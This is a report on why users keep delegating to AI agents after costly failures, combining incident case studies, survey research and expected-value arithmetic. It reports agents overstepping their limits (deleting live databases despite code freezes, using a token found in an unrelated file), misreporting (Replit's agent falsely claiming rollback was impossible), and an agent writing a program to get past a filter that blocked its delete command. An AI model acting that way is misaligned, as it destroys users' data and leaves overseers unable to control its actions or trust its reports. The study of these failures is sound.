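# Why users keep delegating to AI agents after costly failures

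## Agents, delegation and three costly failures

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code, changing files, sending messages or spending money. Software developers use agents to write programs and manage the servers that run them, and other people increasingly use them for office work. Some agents have deleted their users' data, run up bills or acted against clear instructions. Some of those users were using an agent again within days. Why they go back, and whether they are right to, is partly a question of odds and consequences and partly one of psychology. Older research on trust in machines and on industrial accidents is also relevant.

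A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to decide what to do with the answer, so a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent can search files, use login keys and contact outside services, which means that a bad guess can turn directly into a bad action. For example, a chatbot asked how to clear duplicate files off a server returns some commands, while an agent given the same job picks the files and deletes them. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task, including some choice over how to do it.

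Delegation comes in degrees, and the usual word for the degree is autonomy. It covers how much an agent does between one human check and the next, and how much its user lets it touch. An agent that edits one line and then waits has little autonomy. One that works through the night with the password to a company's customer records has a great deal. The failures that matter here are costly ones, in which an agent's action loses its user, or someone else, data, money, time or standing beyond the value of the task. (A clumsy piece of code that the user reads and throws away doesn't count.)

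Several safeguards can keep an agent's mistake from causing a serious loss, and they work at different moments. A permission prompt comes before the action, when the agent asks the user to approve one step and waits for a reply. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has settings for when and how often it checks back, and *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some coders let it act more freely, partly because this saves time. Under a setting called auto-approve, the agent acts without asking about each action. Users can also turn prompts off for some actions only. *Empty Pockets*, an article on The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, gives an example from Cursor, another coding tool. There, an action that goes through an outside company's software needs human approval unless the user has put that software on an "allowlist".

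A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do while it acts. It is a closed-off environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can run freely because little of value is within its reach. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, endorses the advice to run unattended agents only in a sandbox wherever an attacker might take an interest, and to keep home folders, keys and cloud credentials out of it.

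A backup makes a deletion reversible, though it doesn't prevent one. It works only if the copy survives whatever destroyed the original and somebody knows how to restore it. Replit, a software-building platform, offers customers 7 or 28 days of history for a live database, depending on what they pay, according to its *Data recovery* page.

The statement "she kept delegating after the failure" is vague because it covers three separate decisions. Someone whose agent has just deleted a database has to decide whether to use an agent again, how much access to give it (the live database, a test copy or only the program's code), and how closely to check its work, from approving every command to glancing at the result. A good reason for one decision may not be a reason for another. The time an agent saves may well justify using it again, but doesn't by itself justify letting it keep the database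 password. A user who returns to the same agent the next morning but takes away that password is still delegating, but with much less access.

### Jason Lemkin and Replit, July 2025

Lemkin, a technology investor, founded SaaStr, a community for people who work in business software. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with Replit's agent by "vibe coding", or describing the software in ordinary language and letting the AI write it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that three and a half days into the project he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, and that he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

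Then the agent deleted the live database, even though Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* lists the ignored freeze as one of several causes. It says the biggest was that Replit apps at the time used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had never imagined.

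The agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback and it worked, so the data that the first headlines described as lost was back within about a day. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from an AI before relying on it.

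Lemkin was using Replit again on 19 July, the day after he posted about the deletion. On 20 July he said that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such platforms, and seconds later the agent broke another freeze. He kept using the service, though he concluded that it was not ready for commercial use by people who can't program. Replit's chief executive said the company would separate test data from live data and restrict the agent to test data by default. About a week after the deletion, Lemkin was still using Replit and praising "mega improvements", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

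By late 2025 Lemkin had built more than ten live apps with the agent and was calling it part of his team (SaaStr, *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team*, 2025). The following spring he described running the company with three humans and more than 21 agents (SaaStr, *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents*, 2026). His praise deserves some discount because Replit is a business partner; SaaStr (2026) was also advertising classes that Replit would teach at its conference. But the apps are still evidence that he used the agent. The main change in access that he describes came from Replit, which altered the default for everyone. It is hard to tell from his writing how closely he now checks the agent's work.

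### Alexey Grigorev and Claude Code, February 2026

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data and machine learning. He also teaches Terraform, the tool involved in this case, so inexperience doesn't explain what happened. Terraform builds and removes cloud infrastructure (servers, databases, networks) from a written description and records what it has built in a "state file". On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was having Claude Code use Terraform to move a new project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent recommended keeping the new project separate from the existing course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

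*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes the failure step by step. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure and started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old machine that contained the real state file. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, without Grigorev noticing. It then proposed to finish the clean-up with a single command, "terraform destroy", instead of deleting items one at a time. That sounded logical to him, so he let it run. Because the state file now described the live course platform, the command deleted the platform.

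In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he had been working in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the first run was already under way while he was still puzzling over its plan. A prompt might not have stopped the destroy command at the end, because he saw it coming and agreed with it.

The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table held 1,943,200 rows. AWS had also deleted the automatic nightly snapshots with the database. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and AWS staff found a copy on their side that he could not see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and the platform came back online with the homework intact.

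Grigorev never seems to have wavered on using an agent again. He told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude and doesn't "want to go back to the old way", because the tools save so much time. But he now checks the agent's work much more strictly, at least for Terraform. The agent may no longer run Terraform commands, and he reads every plan and carries out every destructive step himself. He also set up backups that don't depend on Terraform, a nightly test that they can be restored, and protection against deletion.

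He changed less about the agent's access. He now keeps the new project in a separate Terraform setup, but in the same AWS account. He thinks the agent shouldn't be able to reach the live database at all, and mentions a post about an agent that, when a filter blocked its delete command, wrote a short program to do the same thing. But he considers full separation too much overhead for a one-man operation, and says he accepts the risk.

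### Jer Crane's PocketOS and Cursor, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version where mistakes are supposed to be harmless.

The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and, without being asked to delete anything, set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a digital key that lets one program control another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine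 seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the agent's level of access. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the easiest path through the menus produced one with too much access. The Daily WTF's commentator asserts that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval prompts, which would matter if true, but offers no confirmation.

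Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion. At that point, the newest backup he could use was three months old, so bookings and new sign-ups since then were gone, and rental firms had no record of customers at the counter. The post drew more than 6.8 million views. The next day, a Sunday, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. The company had kept separate disaster backups offsite, but the deletion had made them appear unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says without qualification that it was in full.

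"I still will absolutely use it every day," Crane said of AI that week, in an interview quoted by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. He added that he had thought his company was protected. He did not say whether he would keep using Cursor, and it is not known whether PocketOS has since changed what its agents can reach or how closely anyone watches them. Railway now delays deletions ordered through its programming interface by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them.

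### Trust, reliance and the question

All three men recovered their data from copies they either didn't know about or believed were gone. They therefore chose to keep using agents after a fright and some lost days, which is a much easier choice than it would be after a permanent loss. Other users may be less lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that reportedly could not air after an agent wiped it from the production server. The three men also told their stories in public, while people who quietly cancel a subscription leave less of a trace, so these cases can't show how common continued use is.

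These cases show why it is risky to infer what people will do from what they say. Trust is a user's belief or attitude about how well an agent will serve them. Reliance is delegating to the agent and accepting the result, whatever the user says about trust. "I will never trust Replit again," Lemkin said after the deletion, as TechSpot reported, but he went on to build more than ten apps with it. Anger may explain part of the gap, and his trust may also have recovered once Replit had changed the product. But he resumed work on 19 July, before any of the announced fixes and while he was publicly asking how anyone could use it for live systems. At that point, at least, he was relying on Replit despite having very little trust in it, so surveying him about trust that weekend would have led to the wrong prediction of his behaviour.

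None of this shows whether he was right to carry on. He and the others may be making a mistake, misled by a lucky recovery or by the pleasure of fast work. Delegating may instead be worth the risk, because the hours saved outweigh an occasional disaster. Or it may be worth the risk for the person who delegates but bad for people who had no say, like the car rental firms that had no part in PocketOS's choice of coding tool.

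## What users do after an agent fails them

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane may not be typical. Three studies from 2026 looked at larger groups. One surveyed experienced users, another analysed tens of thousands of Reddit posts, and a third watched students use an agent for the first time. In each, most people seemed willing to keep delegating after an agent failed them, though often on different terms. But none of the researchers sought out people who had given up on agents, so the true share who keep delegating is probably lower than these studies suggest, possibly much lower.

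### Failures people have had and failures they imagine

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 heavy users of agents. To decide what to ask about, they first collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They then used a language model to find posts describing a "delegation failure", which they define as an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect. For example, an agent that falsely reports having edited a file counts, but one that can't solve a hard programming problem doesn't. They found 4,367 such posts and sorted the failures into 23 types.

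The most common type was an agent running on without making progress (15.4% of the failures), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected plan (11.5%). Taking a drastic step without asking, as Cursor's agent did at PocketOS, accounted for 4.2%. Some of the 23 types are little more than irritations, such as flattering the user or asking permission too often. Much of what the survey covers is therefore milder than the costly failures this report examines, although severity can vary widely within a type. In one scenario for departing from the plan, an agent wipes a live database soon after assuring its user that it would do nothing destructive without asking.

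The survey ran in July and August 2026. Each participant read a short scenario for each of five types of failure and said whether that failure had ever happened to them. If it had, they described the most recent occasion and rated how serious it was and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. If it hadn't, they answered the same questions about how they would react. All ratings ran from 1 to 5. The survey produced 365 sets of ratings: 187 from people who had experienced the failure, 114 from people who hadn't but could imagine it happening in their work, and 64 from people who thought it wouldn't happen to them.

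People who could only imagine a failure rated it 0.60 points more serious than people who had lived through it, and their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points lower. Among people who thought the failure wouldn't happen to them, the gaps were 0.84 and 0.98 points. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each). The statistical model accounts for differences in how harshly people rate failures and how bad each type of failure is, so the gaps don't simply reflect mild types being more common. Mittal and colleagues see a parallel with the gap psychologists have found between risks people read about and risks they experience.

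However, the experienced group rated a real incident, possibly a small one, while the others may have pictured something as bad as the scenario or worse. Going through a failure may make people less afraid of it, or actual failures may be milder than the ones people imagine. Either would lead people to keep delegating, but only the first involves anyone changing their mind, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

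The seriousness ratings may also not fully reflect the work lost to a failure. Mittal and colleagues quote two participants who threw away the agent's work, and one of them redid the job by hand. The participants rated these failures "slightly serious" and "not at all serious".

### What users change

The survey also asked people what they did, or would do, differently in the long run. Mittal and colleagues sort most of the answers into three kinds: changing the agent's instructions, changing its permissions, and checking its work by hand. New instructions were the most common, at 36% of the changes that experienced users described. One participant now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope, and sets limits on time and the number of attempts.

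Changing permissions affects what the agent can access, and reviewing the work by hand affects how closely the user checks it. A new instruction changes neither, so the user is relying on the agent to obey. This is a slightly strange remedy, since ignored instructions were the second most common complaint on Reddit, and Lemkin lost his database despite giving eleven warnings in capital letters. Instructions may work better than they used to, though, since the group of failures that includes ignored instructions fell from 31% of reported failures to 21% over the 18 months of posts.

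It can be hard for users to tell whether an instruction has any effect. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is a case study by a developer who lets three agent tools edit one code repository under shared written rules and has logged every repeatable failure with its fix. The developer was able to replay one failure of behaviour on a current model with its rule removed, and it did not recur. One replay is very little evidence, but it suggests that a user could credit a rule for good behaviour that a newer model would have shown anyway.

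Users also chose different remedies for different types of failure. They tended to change an agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and to start checking its work after it misreported what it had done. One participant now reads the full list of changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing permissions than people who had experienced one. The experienced users leaned towards instructions and checking. Mittal and colleagues think this group was more practical because they already had fixes that worked for them. Another possible explanation is that tighter permissions are inconvenient, and people answering a hypothetical question don't have to live with them. Grigorev gave inconvenience as his reason for not fully separating his agent from the live database.

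*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that users made other kinds of changes. The researchers studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from between 31 January and 26 April 2026, then used a language model to pick out and label the 73,093 in which people described their own use of the agent. The labels covered what the writer cared about (such as cost, privacy or reliability), which part of the agent was involved, whether the writer got what they wanted and, in 44,767 posts, what happened as a result. One researcher then read a sample of 240 excerpts closely.

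On reliability, Ma and colleagues conclude that "repeated failure rarely ended agent use". Users replaced the language model behind the agent, moved the agent to a different host, or gave it less ambitious work. One user was about to replace one model with another, and planned to switch to a cloud service if that also fell short. Another thought OpenClaw had become worse than its rivals, but went back to an older version and waited for it to improve. A third found a small model "kinda useless" for reasoning but kept it for simple questions. These users no longer expected the agent to behave consistently and didn't much trust it, but they still relied on it, as Lemkin did in July 2025.

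OpenClaw's design probably encourages this. Users can swap its language model, so after a bad week with the agent they can blame the model and keep everything else. When things went well, some users gave the agent more access. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

Many users also disliked supervising the agent. Users had got what they wanted in 68% of posts about how well the agent had done a job, compared with 29% of posts about the effort of watching and checking it. This may be one reason users prefer to write a new instruction after a bad experience, since they only have to do that once.

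The claim that users rarely quit after a failure is based on far fewer than 73,093 posts. The language model labeled 1,249 of the posts about reliability as "adoption behavior", but that label covers people who stayed, quit or switched to another tool, so the total doesn't show how many quit. The conclusion comes from reading excerpts, only about 20 of which were from reliability posts with that label. Even if none of those 20 writers had quit, the true share of quitters among such posts could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Some people in the wider sample of excerpts do seem to have given up. One failed to install OpenClaw three times and moved to another product, and another decided that it wasn't worth the time. Most of the reliability complaints are also about agents that stalled or left work unfinished, so they provide little evidence of what people do after losing something they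 can't get back.

### Which failures put users off

Some failures put people off far more than others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, tested this by having 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything much like it. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average ratings were:

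| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Work out which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing students a draft. All 20 students raised this as a concern, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One of them admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a human to review it.

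Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently, but regrets that it acted without their authorization. In a milder case, eight students in the scheduling task were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file to their folder, but had no complaint about the schedule.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that this reaction seems to depend more on an action being both irreversible and visible to outsiders than on the stakes. They had designed the last task, choosing which version of an assignment to submit, to have the highest stakes, yet students trusted the agent with it about as much as with finding a deadline. For the assignment, the agent only named a file, which the student could check before submitting anything, while the email went straight to another person and couldn't be taken back. Checking afterwards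 is only useful if the user can still fix what they find, so only a check before sending would have helped with the email.

The study can't show which of the two properties matters more, because sending the email was the agent's only action that had either. Students also rated the email least successful, so some of the lost trust may be a reaction to weaker writing. Task order may also have contributed, because everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, when the agent was still new to them.

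No student ruled out using OpenClaw again. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, while seven would use it for many everyday ones. They agreed strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use it in future with the right safeguards, and slightly more strongly (4.60) that they would want to approve important actions. However, none of them had lost anything, because they were using fake documents and a test email account.

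In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control, for example by skipping a verification step that was blocking its work. Their willingness averaged 2.14 out of 5, which was 0.90 points lower than for the other types of failure, and they also rated this type the most serious (4.24). Leaks of private information were rated almost as serious (4.14) but had no clear effect on willingness.

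Bypassed controls might be an exception. After most failures, a user can tighten the agent's permissions or add a check and feel safer. Adding another control is much less reassuring when the agent has already gotten around one.

Only 5 of the 17 people who rated bypassed controls had experienced them, so the low average comes mostly from people imagining the failure. Across failure types, willingness ratings based on experience were about 0.9 points higher than imagined ones. About 29% of the ratings for bypassed controls came from experience, compared with 52% for the other types. That difference would explain only roughly 0.2 points of the 0.90-point gap between bypassed controls and the other types. Most of the gap therefore seems real, although 17 raters is a small sample.

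### Why the quitters are missing

The biggest problem with this evidence is selection bias, which arises when the thing a researcher wants to measure affects who ends up in the study. People who give up on agents after a disaster stop posting about them and don't sign up for surveys of agent users, so the people left to study are those who kept using agents.

Surveying only current users can greatly overstate how many people keep delegating after a costly failure, because it misses those who quit. Suppose 1,000 people use agents, 200 of them have a costly failure during the year, and half of those 200 quit for good. At the end of the year, 900 users remain, including 100 who had a costly failure. A survey of these 900 would suggest that everyone who had a costly failure kept delegating, when only 50% did.

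Real surveys also reach a few people who have stopped delegating. If 5 of the 100 quitters still read the forum where the researcher advertises, and reply, the researcher hears from 105 people who have had a costly failure. Of these, 100 are still delegating, so the researcher reports that 95% carry on.

More generally, suppose that a share q of the people who suffer a failure quit, and that a quitter is r times as likely as a stayer to end up in the sample. The share who appear to carry on is then

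(1 − q) / (1 − q + qr).

In the example, half of users quit (q = 0.5), and those who quit are 5% as likely as other users to appear in the survey (r = 0.05). If r stays at 0.05, the survey would show 99% of users carrying on when 10% actually quit, 95% when half quit, and 83% when 80% quit. Very different quitting rates therefore produce fairly similar survey results. A larger sample doesn't help, because it misses the same people, so tens of thousands of Reddit posts can be just as biased as 73 survey responses.

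Selection can also distort the ratings. Suppose the 100 people who quit would have rated the seriousness of their failures 4.5 on average, and the 100 who stayed rated theirs 2.5. The average across both groups is 3.5. Suppose also that people who have never had a failure imagine one accurately and rate it 3.5. A survey of current users would then find that those who have had a failure rate it one point less serious than those who only imagine one. That gap is bigger than the 0.60 that Mittal and colleagues found, even though nobody in this example has become calmer about failures. Their statistical model can't correct for this because the people who quit aren't in the data.

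This bias is probably small for milder failures such as flattery, since few people can have abandoned agents over them. It could be large for failures like a deleted database, which most need explaining. Mittal and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users, and most of their participants used agents many times a day. The direction of the bias is less certain in Ma and colleagues' study, since some people announce on Reddit that they are quitting and then disappear. Ma and colleagues also couldn't tell how many posts came from the same person, so a few enthusiasts could be counted many times.

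The student experiment mostly avoids the problem because all 20 students went through the same unwelcome event and rated it. It is therefore the best evidence here that people don't give up on agents after one bad experience. But the event was a harmless email, and the experiment recorded only the students' stated intentions, 45 minutes after they started.

All three samples also lean towards technical people. In the survey, 45% of participants worked in software engineering and another 32% in research. The students were all studying computer science, and OpenClaw's early users had to be comfortable enough with computers to install it. Programmers usually keep their code under version control, which stores earlier versions so that they can undo a bad change with one command. An office worker whose agent has sent the wrong invoice to a customer has no such command. Failures are often easier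 for programmers to undo, so they have more reason to keep delegating than most people do.

Another difficulty is that users may not recall failures unless prompted. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Of the people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 81% said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The number of Reddit reports of each type of failure also had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of participants who had experienced it. Studies that depend on what people choose to report may therefore give a poor picture of how often agents fail and what users do next.

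### Evidence about stopping

These studies miss what researchers who study technology use call "discontinuance". *Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026), a study of students who practise English with AI, defines it as stopping, suspending, reducing or abandoning a technology after adopting it. The ideal study of agents would recruit people before anything went wrong and then follow everyone who had a costly failure, including those who left.

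Records of real use could partly show what users do after an agent fails them. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions with coding agents to study how the agents fail and how users respond. It describes existing knowledge of how people work with these agents as "largely anecdotal". Session records don't depend on memory, and they show what people did rather than just what they say they would do. But the record of a session that ends badly can't show whether the user came back unless researchers can link it to later sessions.

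Databases of AI incidents are less useful for studying what users do after a failure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, assembled 695 incidents from two public databases. The entries summarise what happened and link to press reports, but the exchange between the person and the agent is among the details they record least consistently. They are even less likely to record whether the person was still using the agent a month later.

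There is more information about firms, but the figures vary widely. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports on a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) cites research by the company CambrianEdge.ai in which 18% of organisations had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives after quality failures and trouble with adoption. Hale's *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals.

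These surveys measure different things. Only the first is about agents in particular, and the third gives a reason unrelated to damage done by an agent. The 74% figure does show that firms often take an agent out of service, which counters the impression that users put up with anything. But a firm can withdraw one agent and keep twenty others, so nearly all of these firms could still be delegating. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes this kind of partial cutback at companies including Adobe and Salesforce, which have learned to deploy fewer agents for more specific purposes.

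Firms can also keep their agents and give them less autonomy. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were working towards allowing this within a year. In August the figure was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

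Such a large change in one month is reason to suspect the samples. VentureBeat surveyed two separate groups of volunteers, with 140 people in the second, and the August group included more people with the final say over buying AI. But the drop was even steeper among those buyers alone, from 88% to 61%, so the mix of respondents doesn't account for it.

Bad experiences are one plausible reason firms became more cautious, though VentureBeat's data doesn't establish the cause. Among the August respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said an agent or other AI feature had passed those tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Of all August respondents, 16% worked at organisations with no autonomous agents. Some of those may have tried agents and given up, but the figure doesn't distinguish them from organisations that never started.

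## When carrying on is the better bet: expected value

People may keep delegating after a costly failure because it still leaves them better off on average. Whether it does depends on how much the agent saves them, how often it fails and how much they lose when it does. Expected value combines these numbers into an average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

### The rule and the break-even loss rate

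Let g be the gain from delegating one task instead of using the best alternative, after subtracting the cost of running the agent and checking its work. Let p be the probability of a costly failure on that task, and L everything such a failure costs. Delegating gives the better average result as long as

g > p × L.

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even loss rate, g / L. If the agent fails more often than that, delegating loses money on average.

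Suppose a small software firm hands routine server jobs to an agent. Each job saves the firm $100, and a serious failure, such as a deleted database, costs it $20,000. The firm breaks even if the agent fails once in 200 jobs, or 0.5% of the time (100 / 20,000). If the agent fails once in 1,000 jobs, the firm gains an average of $80 per job after $20 in failure costs. If it fails once in 100, the firm loses an average of $100 per job.

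If a single $20,000 loss would bankrupt a firm, averages are a poor guide, because the firm wouldn't survive to collect the later gains. L also includes only the firm's own losses, not any its customers suffer.

Taking away an agent's password to the live database changes g, p and L, so delegating to that agent may be worthwhile with narrow access but not with broad access.

### What the last loss should count for

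Suppose the agent has done 200 tasks for the firm and deleted the database on one of them. The $20,000 is gone whether the firm carries on or stops, so it isn't a reason to choose either. The failure still matters as evidence, because it may show that agents fail more often, or that recovery costs more, than the firm thought.

Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe people's tendency to continue with something because they have already put money, effort or time into it. In their field study, theatre customers who had paid more for a season subscription went to more plays over the next six months. Arkes and Blumer attribute the effect to a wish not to look wasteful.

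Lemkin had already spent hundreds of dollars on Replit when the agent deleted his data. He was making the sunk-cost error if he carried on because he had spent that money, but not if he carried on because he could still finish his half-built app, since the value of a finished app lies in the future. The two reasons feel similar, and a user may not know which one is motivating him. One way to check is to imagine a newcomer who takes over the project today with all its records, but who hasn't spent or lost anything on it. If the newcomer would delegate, so should the current user. The same test catches the opposite mistake of dropping a useful agent just because the last failure hurt.

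Sunk costs can also distort the estimate of p. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already invested in a project gave it a higher chance of success. A user who does this will underestimate the failure rate, and may get the wrong answer even if they calculate the expected value correctly. Correcting the estimate may not be enough. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told some participants exactly how likely a project was to succeed, and those participants still showed the effect.

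Escalation of commitment is a related error, in which people put more into a failing course of action, especially one they chose themselves. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students divided an imaginary company's research money. Those who had picked a division that then did badly gave it more money than those who had inherited the choice. The finding has not replicated well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the experiment, one with mixed results and one that failed.

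Escalating after a failure would mean giving the agent bigger jobs or more access in the hope of winning back the loss. Most of the users in the 2026 studies who changed anything did something closer to the opposite, such as adding checks or giving the agent less ambitious work. Carrying on is therefore not escalation in itself, and it may be sensible if the estimate of p supports it.

### How much one failure should change the estimate

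The firm's own record is one failure in 200 tasks, or 0.5%, which is exactly the break-even rate. On that record alone, it would have no reason to prefer either choice. But it probably had some idea of the failure rate before it started, perhaps from other firms or its own tests, and it should combine that with its record.

A Beta distribution is a standard way to do this. It describes uncertainty about a probability using two numbers, a and b, which work like counts of failures and successes already seen. Beta(1, 999) is the belief of someone who has, in effect, already seen one failure in 1,000 tasks. After k failures in n new tasks, the new estimate of the failure rate is

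(a + k) / (a + b + n).

For the firm, this gives (1 + 1) / (1,000 + 200), or 0.17%. That is higher than the 0.1% it started with but well below break-even, so the firm is better off carrying on.

A firm with less evidence might start from Beta(0.1, 99.9). The mean is again 0.1%, but the belief has only the weight of 100 tasks. The same failure now raises the estimate to 1.1 / 300, or 0.37%. Carrying on is still the better bet, though by a smaller margin. The chance that the true failure rate is above break-even is roughly one in four, compared with about 2% for the firm with the stronger belief.

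The size of the loss matters more here than the choice of starting belief. If a failure costs $500,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.02%, and neither firm should carry on:

| Starting belief | Estimated failure rate after the failure | Average result per task if a failure costs $20,000 | Average result per task if a failure costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.17% | +$67 | −$733 |
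| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.37% | +$27 | −$1,733 |

With a $500,000 loss at stake, the firm shouldn't have been delegating in the first place. Its original estimate of 0.1% was already five times the break-even rate, so each task was losing it $400 on average. A user in this position is right to stop after a disaster, because delegating was already a losing bet before it happened.

The timing of the failure also matters. If the database had been lost on the 20th task, the firm with the stronger belief would estimate the risk at 0.20% and carry on, while the other would estimate it at 0.92% and stop. Two sensible users can therefore react in opposite ways to the same failure, and the one who carries on need not be unusually forgiving. This makes it hard to judge from outside whether someone who went back to an agent made a mistake.

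### Making the loss smaller

A user who can't do much about how often an agent fails can often reduce what a failure costs. Suppose the firm facing a $500,000 loss sets up a backup that works 95% of the time, and that restoring from it costs $5,000. The average cost of a failure becomes

0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $500,000 = $29,750.

The break-even failure rate rises from 0.02% to 0.34%, so carrying on is now worthwhile if the estimated failure rate is 0.17%, but not if it is 0.37%. If the backup works 99% of the time, a failure costs $9,950 on average, the break-even rate is about 1%, and carrying on is worthwhile at either estimate.

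Most of the remaining expected loss comes from the rare cases where the backup fails, so testing a backup can be worth as much as having one. These failures may not be so rare, because whatever deletes the original may also delete the copy, as happened with Grigorev's snapshots.

Backups only help with some losses. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) groups an agent's consequential actions into spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A backup can restore deleted data, but it can't recall an email or make a leaked file private again. To guard against those losses, the user has to limit what the agent can do, for example with a spending cap or an account that can draft messages but not send them.

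Narrowing an agent's access usually adds work, because the user has to do by hand whatever the agent no longer can. The rule limits how much extra work is worthwhile. At a failure rate of 0.17% and a loss of $20,000 per failure, failures cost the firm about $33 per task, so a restriction that adds $40 of work to every task loses money even if it prevents every failure. If the loss is $500,000, the limit rises to $833 per task. Grigorev's decision that full separation was too much overhead for one person could be reasonable by this rule, but only if he is right about how much he would lose next time.

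### When the agent changes

The firm's 200 tasks are evidence about the agent that did them. If the company behind the agent replaces the model, the record may not apply to the new one.

Models differ so much that experience with one is a poor guide to another. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether business agents can tell from context what they are allowed to do. In 32.8% of runs where the action was not allowed, agents did harm before they had gathered enough information to judge. The rates for Astra and Sol were only 7.2% and 9.7%, largely because they usually looked up the policy before acting. Even when agents had gathered enough information first, the four strongest set-ups decided correctly at least 97% of the time when the action was not allowed, compared with 55% to 60% for the Doubao-Seed models.

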